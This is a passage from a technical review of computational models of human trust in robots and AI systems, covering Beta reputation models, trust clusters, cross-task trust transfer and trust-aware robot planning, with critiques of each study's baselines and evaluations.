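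The Beta model itself doesn't use the person's behaviour. If two people see the same results and give the same ratings, and one of them then starts ignoring every alert, the model will still predict the same trust for both until the next rating arrives.

It also depends heavily on those ratings, and its error grew as they became rarer. The length of the initial training period mattered less. With a rating every ten trials afterwards, the error was 0.076 after 5 training trials, 0.072 after 10, 0.071 after 20 and 0.068 after 40. Going from 10 to 40 training trials added 30 ratings and reduced the error by 0.004. Halving the later gap between ratings from ten trials to five added only about nine ratings but reduced the error by 0.008. Part of the 0.004 reduction may also be an artefact, because a longer training period leaves only later trials to predict, and most people's trust has settled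 by then.

A recent rating evidently helps a lot in predicting trust, but unfortunately Guo and Yang did not report a baseline that simply repeats the last rating. When the gap is two trials, that rating is never more than two trials old. The baseline would be nearly perfect for the four people who almost always reported very low trust, and good for anyone whose trust had stabilized. The Beta model may well beat it when ratings are rare, since the model can use the drone's results between ratings. Without the comparison, though, we can't tell how much of the model's accuracy comes from those results and how much comes from the ratings.

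### A second task: searching houses

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) tried the same model on a different problem. Forty-five people guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses. At each one, a drone recommended either entering directly or sending in an armoured robot first. The robot protected the soldier but took about ten seconds to deploy. If the soldier entered without it and there was a threat inside, the soldier lost five points of health.

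Bhat and colleagues counted a recommendation as a success if following it at that house gave a better combination of health and time than doing the opposite. They judged it by its result because a recommendation of this kind isn't simply right or wrong. With this scoring, the model can be used for an agent that has to weigh one goal against another.

The average RMSE was 0.127, even though the model had 20 training ratings and another one every five houses. It was 0.064 in the drone experiment, which had the same gap between ratings and half as many training ratings. One possible reason is that every mistake adds the same w_f to β, whether it sends the robot into an empty house, which wastes ten seconds, or the soldier into an occupied one, which gets him hurt. People probably forgive the wasted time more easily than the injury. The drone experiment had a milder version of this problem, since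 a false alarm and a missed threat both counted as one failure.

Bhat and colleagues fitted the model afresh to people doing the new task, so these two results don't test it on a held-out task. They show that the update rule can be reused, but not that the four numbers fitted to someone on one task will predict their trust on another task.

The drone in this experiment also used its trust estimate to plan its recommendations. For this, Bhat and colleagues assumed that a person accepts a recommendation with probability equal to their trust, so a person with trust of 0.7 accepts with probability 0.7 and otherwise does the opposite. They did not test this assumption against participants' choices, and they suggest trying other models of behaviour in future work.

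### Three patterns of trust

The average errors hide large differences between people. Guo and Yang used k-means clustering to group participants who had similar values on two measures, the model's RMSE for each person and the average logarithm of that person's trust ratings. Taking logarithms stretches differences near zero, so it separates people who hardly trust the drones from everyone else.

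In the largest group, called Bayesian decision makers, trust rises and falls with the agent's results and then settles, much as the model predicts. Disbelievers report low trust throughout, so they are also easy to predict. Oscillators' trust keeps swinging up and down, and the model predicts it badly.

Bhat and colleagues found the same three groups in the house-search task. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also found them, using data from 130 people working with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Of these people, 91 were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators.

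The method makes the groups likely to recur, though it is still encouraging that they do. All three analyses sorted people by how much they trusted the agent and how badly the model predicted their trust. Most datasets sorted this way will contain some people whose trust is high and well predicted, some whose trust is low and well predicted, and some whose trust is badly predicted. "Oscillator" is therefore partly a name for anyone whose trust the model can't explain. Some of these people may be reacting to things missing from the drone's record, such as whether they had already spotted the threat themselves.

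For the 14 oscillators, the fitted α and β started at 3.83 and 3.47 on average. Each success added only 0.04 to α, and each failure added only 0.07 to β. With those values, predicted trust is about 0.53 at the start and still about 0.53 after 66 successes and 34 failures. In effect, the model does not respond to the agent's performance and predicts a flat line with a wide scatter around it. The average RMSE for this group was 0.243, or about 24 points on a scale of 100.

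### Can personality predict the pattern?

Knowing a user's pattern in advance would let an agent rely on the Beta model for most people and ask oscillators for ratings more often. The clustering can't identify the pattern in advance, because it needs a whole session of ratings.

Researchers have therefore looked for personal traits that distinguish the groups. In the house-search task, disbelievers were less extroverted than oscillators and had lower expectations of automation than either other group. Oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers, but they reported their frustration after the task, so it could not have been used for prediction.

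Among the 130 users of the threat detector, the groups differed in seven traits: extraversion, neuroticism, intellect, positive mood, belief in traditional gender roles, the expectation that automation would improve one's work, and the expectation that it would be nearly perfect. Oscillators again scored highest on extraversion, and disbelievers again had the lowest expectations of perfection. These two links are more credible than the rest because they appeared in two separate samples.

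They are still too weak to predict an individual's pattern. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, a decision tree, which sorts people using a series of yes-or-no questions about their traits, was 70.0% accurate. But 91 of the 130 people were Bayesian decision makers, so giving everyone that label would be just as accurate.

Other classifiers trained on the same people's traits did little better. Four of five methods classified 19 of the 26 people in the test set correctly (73.1%). Always guessing the largest group would have got about 18 right. The best method, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.64. F1 is stricter than accuracy here because it reflects both how many of a group's members a classifier finds and how many of its guesses for that group are right. Always guessing the largest group would score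 about 0.57 when F1 is averaged over the groups in proportion to their size.

The random forest did much better across all 130 people, identifying 20 of the 25 disbelievers and 12 of the 14 oscillators, but it had trained on most of them. The test set may also be slightly contaminated, because the seven traits were chosen for differing between the groups in the full dataset, which included the 26 people in the test. So far, an agent can learn very little from a personality questionnaire about which pattern a new user will follow.

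### Trust that spreads between teammates

People also form opinions of a machine from what others say about it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model to teams in which two people share two drones. When a person works with a drone, α and β grow in proportion to the shares of correct and incorrect decisions it made in that session, so a session can count as a partial success. When the teammate works with the drone and reports how much they trust it, the person's own α and β shift toward the teammate's view, by an amount that depends on how far apart the two opinions are and how much the person trusts the teammate.

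As an invented example, suppose you have never seen a drone fly, and your α and β for it are both 10, so your trust in it is 0.5. A teammate whom you trust at 0.8 reports trusting the drone at 0.9. If your weight for favorable reports is 10, α grows by 10 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 3.2, and your trust in the drone rises to 0.57.

Fifteen pairs of people tested the model over 15 sessions, with one drone that was right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. The model's RMSE was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 without the teammate's reports.

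Guo and colleagues fitted six numbers to each person's 16 ratings of a drone and measured the error on those same ratings, so these are not prediction errors in the same sense as Guo and Yang's 0.072. The version without reports had only four numbers, so it was bound to fit less well. It also could not change its estimate in a session where the teammate had the drone. The improvement is large enough to suggest that the reports mattered, but a test on later sessions or new pairs would be more convincing.

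### Updating trust during a task

All these versions update their estimate only after a task or session ends. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, update the estimate 20 times within one task. In their experiment a robot arm carries a tile around an obstacle to a target.

The person first guides the arm by hand to demonstrate the task. The system learns a reward function from these demonstrations, so no one has to write out in advance what counts as good performance. The function scores each small movement between −1 and 1 according to how well it matches the demonstrations. A score above a threshold adds to α, and a score below it adds to β. Larger rewards and penalties add more, and a discount factor gives older experience less weight.

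The only participant was a 25-year-old man with technical experience of robots. He rated his trust on a seven-point scale after each run, and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages. They then held the model's parameters constant and compared it with their own implementation of Guo and Yang's model on five new runs.

| Test run | Reported trust | Error of the original Beta model | Error of the version that updates within a task |
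|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moderate distrust | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | moderate distrust | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | high distrust | 19.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | high distrust | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | high distrust | 18.2 | 0.2 |

The errors are in percentage points. The original model did better on the first two runs, in which the robot succeeded, but the new version did much better once the robot began failing and trust dropped. This fits the earlier point that a model which never discounts old experience reacts slowly to change.

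The ratings allow a rough comparison with a baseline that repeats the participant's previous rating. Moderate distrust counted as 30% and high distrust as 10%, so this baseline would have been 20 points off on run 3 and exactly right on runs 2, 4 and 5. Its average error over those four runs is 5 points, compared with 3.4 for the new version and 14 for the original. The baseline had an advantage because it uses ratings from the test, which neither model received. Even so, one participant and one real change in trust provide only weak evidence that the new version predicts better than the baseline.

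The trust estimates within each run are untested. In the first run, predicted trust fell from 16% to below 10% by the halfway point, then rose to 21%. The man rated his trust only at the end, so no one knows whether it followed that path.

### Other update rules

A simpler way to keep a model responsive is to give it a constant learning rate. After each experience, the model in *The Architecture of Trust* (Alzahrani and Ahmad, 2025) moves trust a quarter of the way toward the quality of that experience, however long the person has worked with the robot. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes a similar rule for advice from an AI model. If ten failures in a row each count as an experience of zero, trust falls from 0.61 to 0.03 at the constant rate of one quarter, compared with 0.52 in the earlier Beta example. People's trust probably falls to somewhere between these two values, and an experiment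 that suddenly changed an agent's reliability could measure how far.

In Alzahrani and Ahmad's model, experience depends on the robot's performance, the person's control over the decision and the risk involved. They tested it with a robot that gave advice in a card-matching game, and found that participants' scores on a trust questionnaire were related to the model's estimates. Some of that agreement may be built in, because the model's starting value already includes a trust questionnaire score. Oddly, when the person is in control and the risk is low, good performance by the robot lowers the experience value as much as poor performance does when the risk is high.

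The Beta model also leaves out task difficulty, so it predicts the same loss of trust whether a drone misses a threat hidden in fog or one in plain view. Ding, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*, represent a person's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately, and let both fall as tasks get harder. In their model, the person weighs both against the possible rewards when deciding whether to accept the AI's answer. With 21 participants, the model predicted acceptance with 97.6% accuracy, which can't be compared with an RMSE of 0.072 for predicted trust ratings.

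*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for adjusting people's trust in AI systems while they use them, goes further in that direction. It keeps the Beta distribution but adds acceptances to α and rejections to β. This gives an estimate of how likely the person is to accept the next output, which *CRiDiT* treats as evidence of how trustworthy the person finds the system. Unlike Guo and Yang's model, this approach takes behaviour into account, but it brings back the problem of telling trust from reliance. If every response counts equally, a model of this kind would miss the fall in trust shown in the invented record at the start of this reference, because the acceptance rate there stayed the same.

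The testbed's starting estimate of trust has a more basic flaw. It comes from a questionnaire that includes items on privacy concerns and risk aversion, and *CRiDiT* scores these items in the same direction as the others. A user who worries more about privacy therefore gets a higher starting estimate.

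## Household robots and self-driving cars: predicting trust on tasks not yet seen

OPTIMo and the Beta model both represent a person's trust in an agent as a single level at any given time. That is reasonable for a drone that only follows roads or only detects threats, but not for a household robot that picks up cups reliably but navigates poorly. *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks* (Soh, Pan and colleagues, 2018) therefore models trust separately for each task, including tasks the person has never seen the robot attempt. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) extends this work with a third model and new tests.

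### What people inferred from two demonstrations

The data came from 32 people, with an average age of 24, who responded to advertisements online and on a university campus. In the household part of the study, they watched a Fetch robot, which is mobile and has one arm, in a lab that resembled a studio apartment. Six of the robot's tasks involved picking up and placing objects such as an apple or a glass cup, and six involved navigation, such as going to the door or following a person. In the driving part, participants wore a virtual reality headset and sat in a simulated self-driving car. The driving tasks were six parking tasks and six road tasks, which included lane merges and roundabouts.

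Participants first sorted the tasks in each category into easy and difficult. They rated their trust in the robot on three of the tasks, from 1 to 7, then watched it attempt two others and rated the same three again. Both demonstrations came from the same category and difficulty level, and the robot either succeeded at both or failed at both. The failures were fairly mild, such as the arm missing the object or the car stopping short of its parking space.

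Trust carried over mainly between tasks of the same category. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in another task differed from their trust in the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points if it was in the same category and 1.78 points if it was in the other. The demonstrations also changed trust in tasks outside the category, but by less than within it. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because the can was similar in shape to the soda bottle the robot had already picked up.

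Soh and colleagues also conclude that success on a hard task carries over to easy tasks more readily than the reverse. Among people who watched the car succeed, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the demonstrated one by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. The household averages were 0.5 and 2.0. (The paper's text swaps these two household figures, presumably by mistake, since that order contradicts its conclusion.)

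That is plausible, but the distances don't measure transfer alone. People probably trusted the robot with easy tasks from the start. After it succeeded at a hard task, they would rate both tasks highly, even if the demonstration had taught them nothing about the easy one.

Failures seemed to work in the opposite direction, with a failure on an easy task lowering trust in the agent on harder ones, but the result was not statistically significant. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, ran a much larger experiment in which 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. They bid less after more errors, averaging 27 cents after one and 21 cents after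 five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.16). In a questionnaire, participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be did fall more after errors on easy diagrams (p = 0.036). The difficulty of a failed task may therefore affect people's stated expectations more than their behavior.

Soh and colleagues also compared the task ratings with a general questionnaire about trust in the robot. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.94 for tasks that matched the demonstrations in category and difficulty, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks in the other category. A single trust score is therefore nearly enough to gauge trust in a robot that keeps doing the same kind of work, but it is much less informative when the work changes.

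### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues represent a person's trust in a robot as a function that takes a task and returns a number from 0 to 1. Watching the robot do one task can change the person's trust in it for every other task. In an example on the research group's website, CLeAR NUS, Bob's predicted trust in the robot's ability to follow a person starts at 0.64. After he sees the robot navigate well, the prediction rises to about 0.90, although he still hasn't seen it follow anyone.

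To do this, a model needs information about which tasks resemble each other. It gets this from a short description of each task and GloVe, a published set of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, 50 in this case, that represents how a word is used. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The model averages the vectors of all the words in a description to get a single vector for the task.

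Many differences between words have nothing to do with trust, so training also produces a smaller "task space", a map on which tasks lie close together if people tend to trust the agent similarly on them. The models received no information about the tasks' categories or difficulty, but tasks of the same category and difficulty still ended up near each other on the map.

A model needs only a description to place a new task in the task space. Soh and colleagues gave one model a history in which the robot navigated around obstacles successfully but failed to pick up a lemon. The model then predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table", 0.81 for "Navigate while following a path" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana". But it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". That description resembles those of ordinary navigation tasks, and the word vectors contain no information about what is physically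 possible. Averaging the word vectors also discards word order, so "carry the cup to the table" and "carry the table to the cup" would get the same prediction.

The sensible predictions in this example are also hard to check, because no participant saw a success in one category and a failure in the other.

### A Gaussian process, a recurrent network and a hybrid

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here, each function gives every task a hidden score, and a higher score means more trust. The closer two tasks are on the map, the more strongly the model relates their scores. The strength of this relation is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the tasks, so it is 0.8 for tasks 0.47 apart and 0.2 for tasks 1.27 apart.

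When the robot succeeds at a task, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise the scores of that task and similar ones. It then converts each score, and the remaining uncertainty about it, into trust. In an invented example, trust starts at 0.5 for every task, the scores have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25.

| Task | Similarity to the task watched | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure |
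|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a lemon (watched) | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Pick up an apple | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Go to the door | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

This plain version can't represent difficulty, because every task starts at the same level and a failure has an equal and opposite effect to a success. Soh and colleagues tried letting the starting score vary with the word vectors. They also tried giving the model an imaginary past success and an imaginary past failure, whose positions on the map are learned from the training data. If the imaginary failure lies among the difficult tasks, trust in those tasks starts low, and real successes have to outweigh it. The version with imaginary experience made better predictions in every test.

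People may not follow Bayes' rule, so the recurrent neural network learns its update rule from the data. Its memory is a list of numbers that summarises everything a person has watched, and it represents each task by another list of the same length. To predict trust, it multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products and applies the logistic function to the sum.

In an invented example, the list for grasping a cup is (2, 0), the list for going to the door is (0, 2), and the memory is (0.5, 0.5). Both sums are 1, which gives trust of 0.73 in each task. If a failed grasp changes the memory to (−0.5, 0.4), trust falls to 0.27 for grasping but only to 0.69 for going to the door.

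The network changes its memory with gated recurrent units, which learn how much to keep and how much to replace:

new memory = (1 − v) × old memory + v × proposed memory

The value of v lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the task, the outcome and the current memory. When v is near 0, the demonstration hardly changes anything.

The hybrid model updates its estimates with the Gaussian process's Bayesian step and adds a correction from a small neural network. The correction was sometimes large when the Bayesian step was close to zero, so it did more than fine-tune that step. But the predictions got worse when Soh and colleagues removed the Bayesian step, perhaps because data from 32 people was too little for a network to learn the whole update.

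The model uses the same map and update rule for everyone. It updates for a new person using only the tasks and outcomes they watch, so unlike Guo and Yang's model, it doesn't need any ratings from them. The drawback is that two new people who watch the same demonstrations get identical predictions, even if one is naturally much more trusting.

### Tests on new people and new tasks

For the held-out person test, Soh and colleagues repeatedly left out about three participants and trained the models on the rest. For the held-out task test, they left out one task's ratings at a time and trained on the other 11. The table gives the MAE on a scale from 0 to 1. The linear model uses a single level of trust for all tasks and updates it in a similar way to OPTIMo, but without the takeovers.

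| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Recurrent network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary experience | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Gaussian process with varying starting scores | 0.176 | 0.197 | 0.174 | 0.202 |
| Plain Gaussian process | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
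| Linear, one level of trust | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all four columns. It was typically off by about one point on the original seven-point scale, which was 0.1 to 0.4 of a point better than the linear model. Many of the standard errors are around 0.01, so the small differences among the top three models mean little.

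Transfer between tasks may not explain the improvement. In driving, the plain Gaussian process transfers trust between similar tasks, yet it did no better than the linear model on new people (both had an error of 0.208). The error fell to 0.176 only with the imaginary experience, which lets tasks start at different levels of trust. Much of the gain in driving may therefore come from knowing which tasks people distrust before they have seen any demonstrations. The scores also include ratings people gave before the demonstrations, when there was no interaction history to learn from.

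A baseline that predicts each task's average rating would have helped separate the two explanations in the held-out person test, but Soh and colleagues didn't report one. They also didn't report a last-rating baseline, which could have used each person's first rating of a task to predict their second.

Trust was about as easy to predict on new tasks as for new people, but the new tasks resembled tasks in the training data. When Soh and colleagues left out the T-junction with other cars, for instance, the training data still included the same participants' ratings of the empty T-junction and the lane merge with other cars. No test combined new people with new tasks, and none trained a model on the household robot and tested it on the car, although the same people had rated both. Each person watched only two demonstrations in each part of the study, so it can't show whether the predictions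 would stay accurate over weeks of living with a robot.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, offer evidence from a much wider range of tasks that descriptions can help predict transfer. They collected 18,972 examples in which a person saw how a language model answered one question and reported whether this changed their expectations for another. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's expectations didn't change.

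Vafa and colleagues scored their predictions of belief change by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair of questions where beliefs changed above a random pair where they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions belonged to the same task raised the score to 0.69. BERT, a small language model given the text of both questions, reached 0.81, which suggests that the wording contains useful information that a task label doesn't capture.

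The 0.81 is probably inflated, because Vafa and colleagues built the test set from pairs that BERT had ranked as especially likely or especially unlikely to change beliefs. They also predicted the majority response of at least eight people, and one person's response would be harder to predict.

### When people decide whether to delegate

Soh and colleagues' participants only watched and rated, so the study has no reliance decisions to predict. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, added these decisions in an online game with 400 people. Players first supervised a drone searching for targets and saw its results. They then decided whether to let it make maps and fight fires, without seeing how it did. In each round, they could delegate to the drone or spend points to take control.

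Mapping required the same skill as searching, taking pictures in bad weather. Fire-fighting required a different skill but, like searching, involved choosing between a safe target and a risky one. People's estimates of the drone's capability changed less between searching and mapping (0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.17). Their estimates of its tendency to take risks changed more between searching and mapping (0.22) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.16). So two tasks can be similar in one respect and different in another, which is difficult to capture on a single map of trust in capability.

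Overall trust was also a poor summary for predicting delegation. Xie and colleagues compared models by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A model with only the trust rating scored 82 points worse than one that also included perceived capability, perceived appetite for risk and the player's own preference. Players who preferred risky targets delegated more to a drone that seemed to share that preference, while cautious players delegated less to such a drone. Some of the 82-point difference may come from adding the player's own preference rather than from a richer form of trust. Xie and colleagues fitted and compared the models on the same choices, so they did not test the predictions on new people.

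Half the players believed that another person was steering the drone. They reported more trust than the others, but did not delegate significantly more often. A model that predicted their trust ratings perfectly could still have overestimated how often they delegated.

### How far expectations follow an AI system

An AI assistant can switch from editing an essay to planning a trip within one conversation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how such a switch affects people's expectations. In the experiment, 240 people worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks, in varying order. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time in grammar checking, 60% in travel planning and 90% in answering questions about pictures.

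Each task had ten trials. On every trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct solution. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. This belief about accuracy is narrower than trust, but it is close to the trust in capability that Soh and colleagues measured.

People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next task about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis that pooled all participants gave 4.3 points. Two people who finished a task at 50 and 90 would begin the next one roughly 12 to 17 points apart, but a baseline that reuses the last rating would predict a 40-point gap. A predictor should therefore carry over only part of the last rating when the task changes.

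Some of that carry-over probably arises because some people give high estimates on every task, whatever the AI did. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over fell from 3 points to 0.4, which was not significantly different from zero. This method probably understates the effect, because each person switched tasks only twice, and someone who starts the second task unusually optimistic is also likely to finish it optimistic.

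The AI's accuracy on the previous task is more reliable evidence, because the researchers controlled the order of the tasks. Each additional 10 points of accuracy raised people's starting belief on the next task by 0.9 points. By that estimate, people who had just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right would start about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right.

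A model can use the pooled figure to predict a new user's starting belief, since for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the user's last rating was high because of their temperament or because of the AI. For a developer who wants to know how much a good performance on one task will raise expectations for another, the relevant figure is the 5 points, which is a small effect.

Participants also distinguished little between the tasks in advance. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for the previous belief, starting beliefs for the three tasks were within about 3 points of each other, although the AI's actual accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found a similar tendency among 203 people who estimated how many trivia questions an AI system or another person had answered correctly. A model with a separate ability for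 each of four topics predicted people's last four estimates of the AI's scores better than a model with one general ability (average log-likelihoods of −1.72 and −1.82). So people did distinguish between the topics, but they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after seeing its scores. A map of tasks that works for household robots may therefore exaggerate how much trust in an AI assistant differs between tasks.

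Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. Biswas and colleagues calculated the Bayesian step from what people had said they would believe if the AI's next answer were right or wrong. If someone's belief was 60 and they said a correct answer would raise it to 64, the Bayesian step after a correct answer was 4 points, but the typical change was about 2. A model that took its step size from such answers would therefore overestimate how much beliefs change.

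The true shortfall may be smaller than half. Many people's hypothetical answers were inconsistent, and the strictest quality check left only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials. Random errors in the remaining answers would also make people look less responsive than they were. Soh and colleagues' models avoid this problem because they learn from people's actual ratings how strongly to update.

Beliefs predicted reliance. A 10-point increase in belief raised the odds of delegating to the AI by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%, each with the other held constant. But the link between belief and delegation was a little over half as strong for picture questions as for grammar questions, possibly because people already delegated most of the picture questions. A model that correctly predicts someone's expectations for a new task may still need data from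 that task to predict what they will do.

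## A table-clearing robot that infers trust from human interventions

How people treat an agent also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone with moderate trust in a robot may let it carry a plastic bottle but not a wine glass. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis et al., 2018) presents a model that accounts for this difference, infers trust from a person's interventions, and uses the estimate to plan the robot's next action. An extended version, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), adds a robot that can fail.

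A robot arm clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table, one at a time. Once the arm starts moving toward an object, the person can stay put or intervene by picking it up. Each object earns or loses points for the team.

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stays put, robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person stays put, robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
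| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying put can't lose any points with a bottle. With the can, it gains points on average only if the robot succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, and with the glass, more than three-quarters of the time.

### How trust changes, and how it affects choices

The data came from 222 people who did the task online using videos of the robot. They answered four questions about their trust before the task and after each object, and the researchers averaged the answers into a rating from 1 to 7.

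The first part of the model describes how trust changes:

new trust = a × old trust + c + noise

The values of a and c depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened. For example, if a were 0.8 and c were 1.4 after a success, trust of 4 would rise to 4.6, but trust of 6 would rise only to 6.2. In the fitted model, successes raised trust most when it was low, and failures lowered it most when it was high. After an intervention, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

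The second part predicts what the person will do. It first converts trust into b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object, and then combines that belief with the points at stake:

probability of staying put = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

S is the logistic function that OPTIMo also uses. Suppose that a trusting person gives the robot a 95% chance of success with any object, and a distrustful person gives it 70%. The formula then gives these probabilities of staying put:

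| Person | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| Distrustful | 67% | 55% | 35% |

The two people behave almost the same way with a bottle but very differently with the glass. The trusting person's 72% for bottles looks too low because of the formula. A bottle is worth at most one point, and S(1) is 0.73, so even someone certain of success would intervene 27% of the time. Chen and colleagues could have avoided this by estimating from the data how strongly people respond to points.

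### Weighing an acceptance by its risk

To infer trust, the model uses the same probabilities in reverse. Suppose the robot initially gives a new user a 50% chance of being the trusting person in the table. If the user leaves it alone with the glass, Bayes' rule gives:

0.50 × 0.92 / (0.50 × 0.92 + 0.50 × 0.35) = 0.72

The same calculation for each object and response gives these chances that the user is trusting:

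| What the user does | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 52% | 61% | 72% |
| Intervenes | 46% | 26% | 11% |

It would take about twelve accepted bottles to provide as much evidence of trust as one accepted glass. A plain acceptance rate ignores this. If a user lets the robot take three bottles and then stops it at the glass, their acceptance rate is 75%, but the chance that they are trusting is only about 14%. (This leaves out any trust they gained from watching the bottles.)

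A response is informative when trusting and distrustful people would probably respond differently, so higher stakes don't always make it more informative. If the penalty for breaking the glass were 100 points, even the trusting person would intervene about 90% of the time, and an intervention would reveal very little about trust.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) estimates how trust affects intervention from the observed behaviour of 33 people supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. Every failure carried the same penalty, but the robot failed on 3% of attempts when its path was clear and 25% when there were obstacles. The model has only two trust levels, high and low. When the path was clear, people left the robot alone with probability 1.00 if their trust was high and 0.97 if it was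 low. When there were obstacles, the probabilities were 0.94 and 0.43.

Starting from even odds, an accepted easy attempt therefore raises the probability of high trust to 51%, and an accepted hard one raises it to 69%. The 0.43 estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.15, because people were seldom in the low-trust state. The 1.00 estimate is also risky to use unchanged because it implies that a highly trusting person never interrupts an easy attempt. A single interruption, even an accidental one, would then reduce the probability of high trust to zero.

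### Choosing the next object

Chen and colleagues combined the two parts in a POMDP, a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can see which objects are left, but it has to infer the person's trust. Like OPTIMo, it keeps a probability for each possible trust level (seven here) and updates these probabilities using both the person's response and the outcome.

The planner chooses the object with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the task, accounting for how each action affects later trust. Suppose the robot never drops anything and is equally likely to be working with the trusting or the distrustful person from earlier. Taking the glass immediately earns an average of 3 × (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.35), or about 1.9 points. If clearing the bottles first raised the chance that the person is trusting to 80%, the glass would earn about 2.4. Waiting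 loses almost no reward, because the robot has to clear the bottles anyway.

The robot in the experiments also never failed, though participants didn't know this. When controlled by the POMDP, it typically took the three bottles first, then the can, and the glass last. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used a "myopic" robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass.

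Each additional object multiplies the number of possible situations, so the computation needed for this kind of planning grows quickly. Chen and colleagues estimate that their algorithm could handle about nine objects. For larger tasks, they suggest algorithms that plan only from the current situation instead of preparing for every possible one in advance.

### Did the robot need to estimate trust?

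The trust model fitted people's choices only slightly better than a model in which each person's belief in the robot never changes (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40). But the trust model uses two parameters per object to predict choices, and the simpler model uses one. After the AIC penalty for extra parameters, they are practically tied (318.7 and 318.8, where lower is better). The 2018 paper reports the same log-likelihoods for its 76 participants, so these values probably don't describe all 222 people in the later dataset.

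The behavioural experiments produced clearer results. Chen and colleagues tested both robots with new participants, 201 online and 20 working with a real robot arm. They report the difference in team reward as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

| Experiment | Difference in reward (d) | Fewer interventions on the can | Fewer interventions on the glass |
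|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 201 people | 0.4 (p = 0.006) | 54% | 31% |
| Real robot, 20 people | 1.5 (p = 0.004) | 100% | 71% |

The table compares the POMDP robot with the myopic one. Planning around trust clearly improved teamwork, but this is only indirect evidence that the robot estimated trust well. A robot programmed to take the bottles first, whatever the person did, might have earned just as much reward, but the experiments did not include one. Participants completed the trust questionnaire throughout, but Chen and colleagues don't report how closely the robot's estimates matched the participants' answers.

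The 2018 paper compares the POMDP with a robot that only tries to maximise trust. The two behaved similarly in this task, and the POMDP earned significantly more reward only over 10,000 simulated runs. The simulated people followed the same model that the POMDP uses for planning, so the runs can't show whether the model describes real people accurately.

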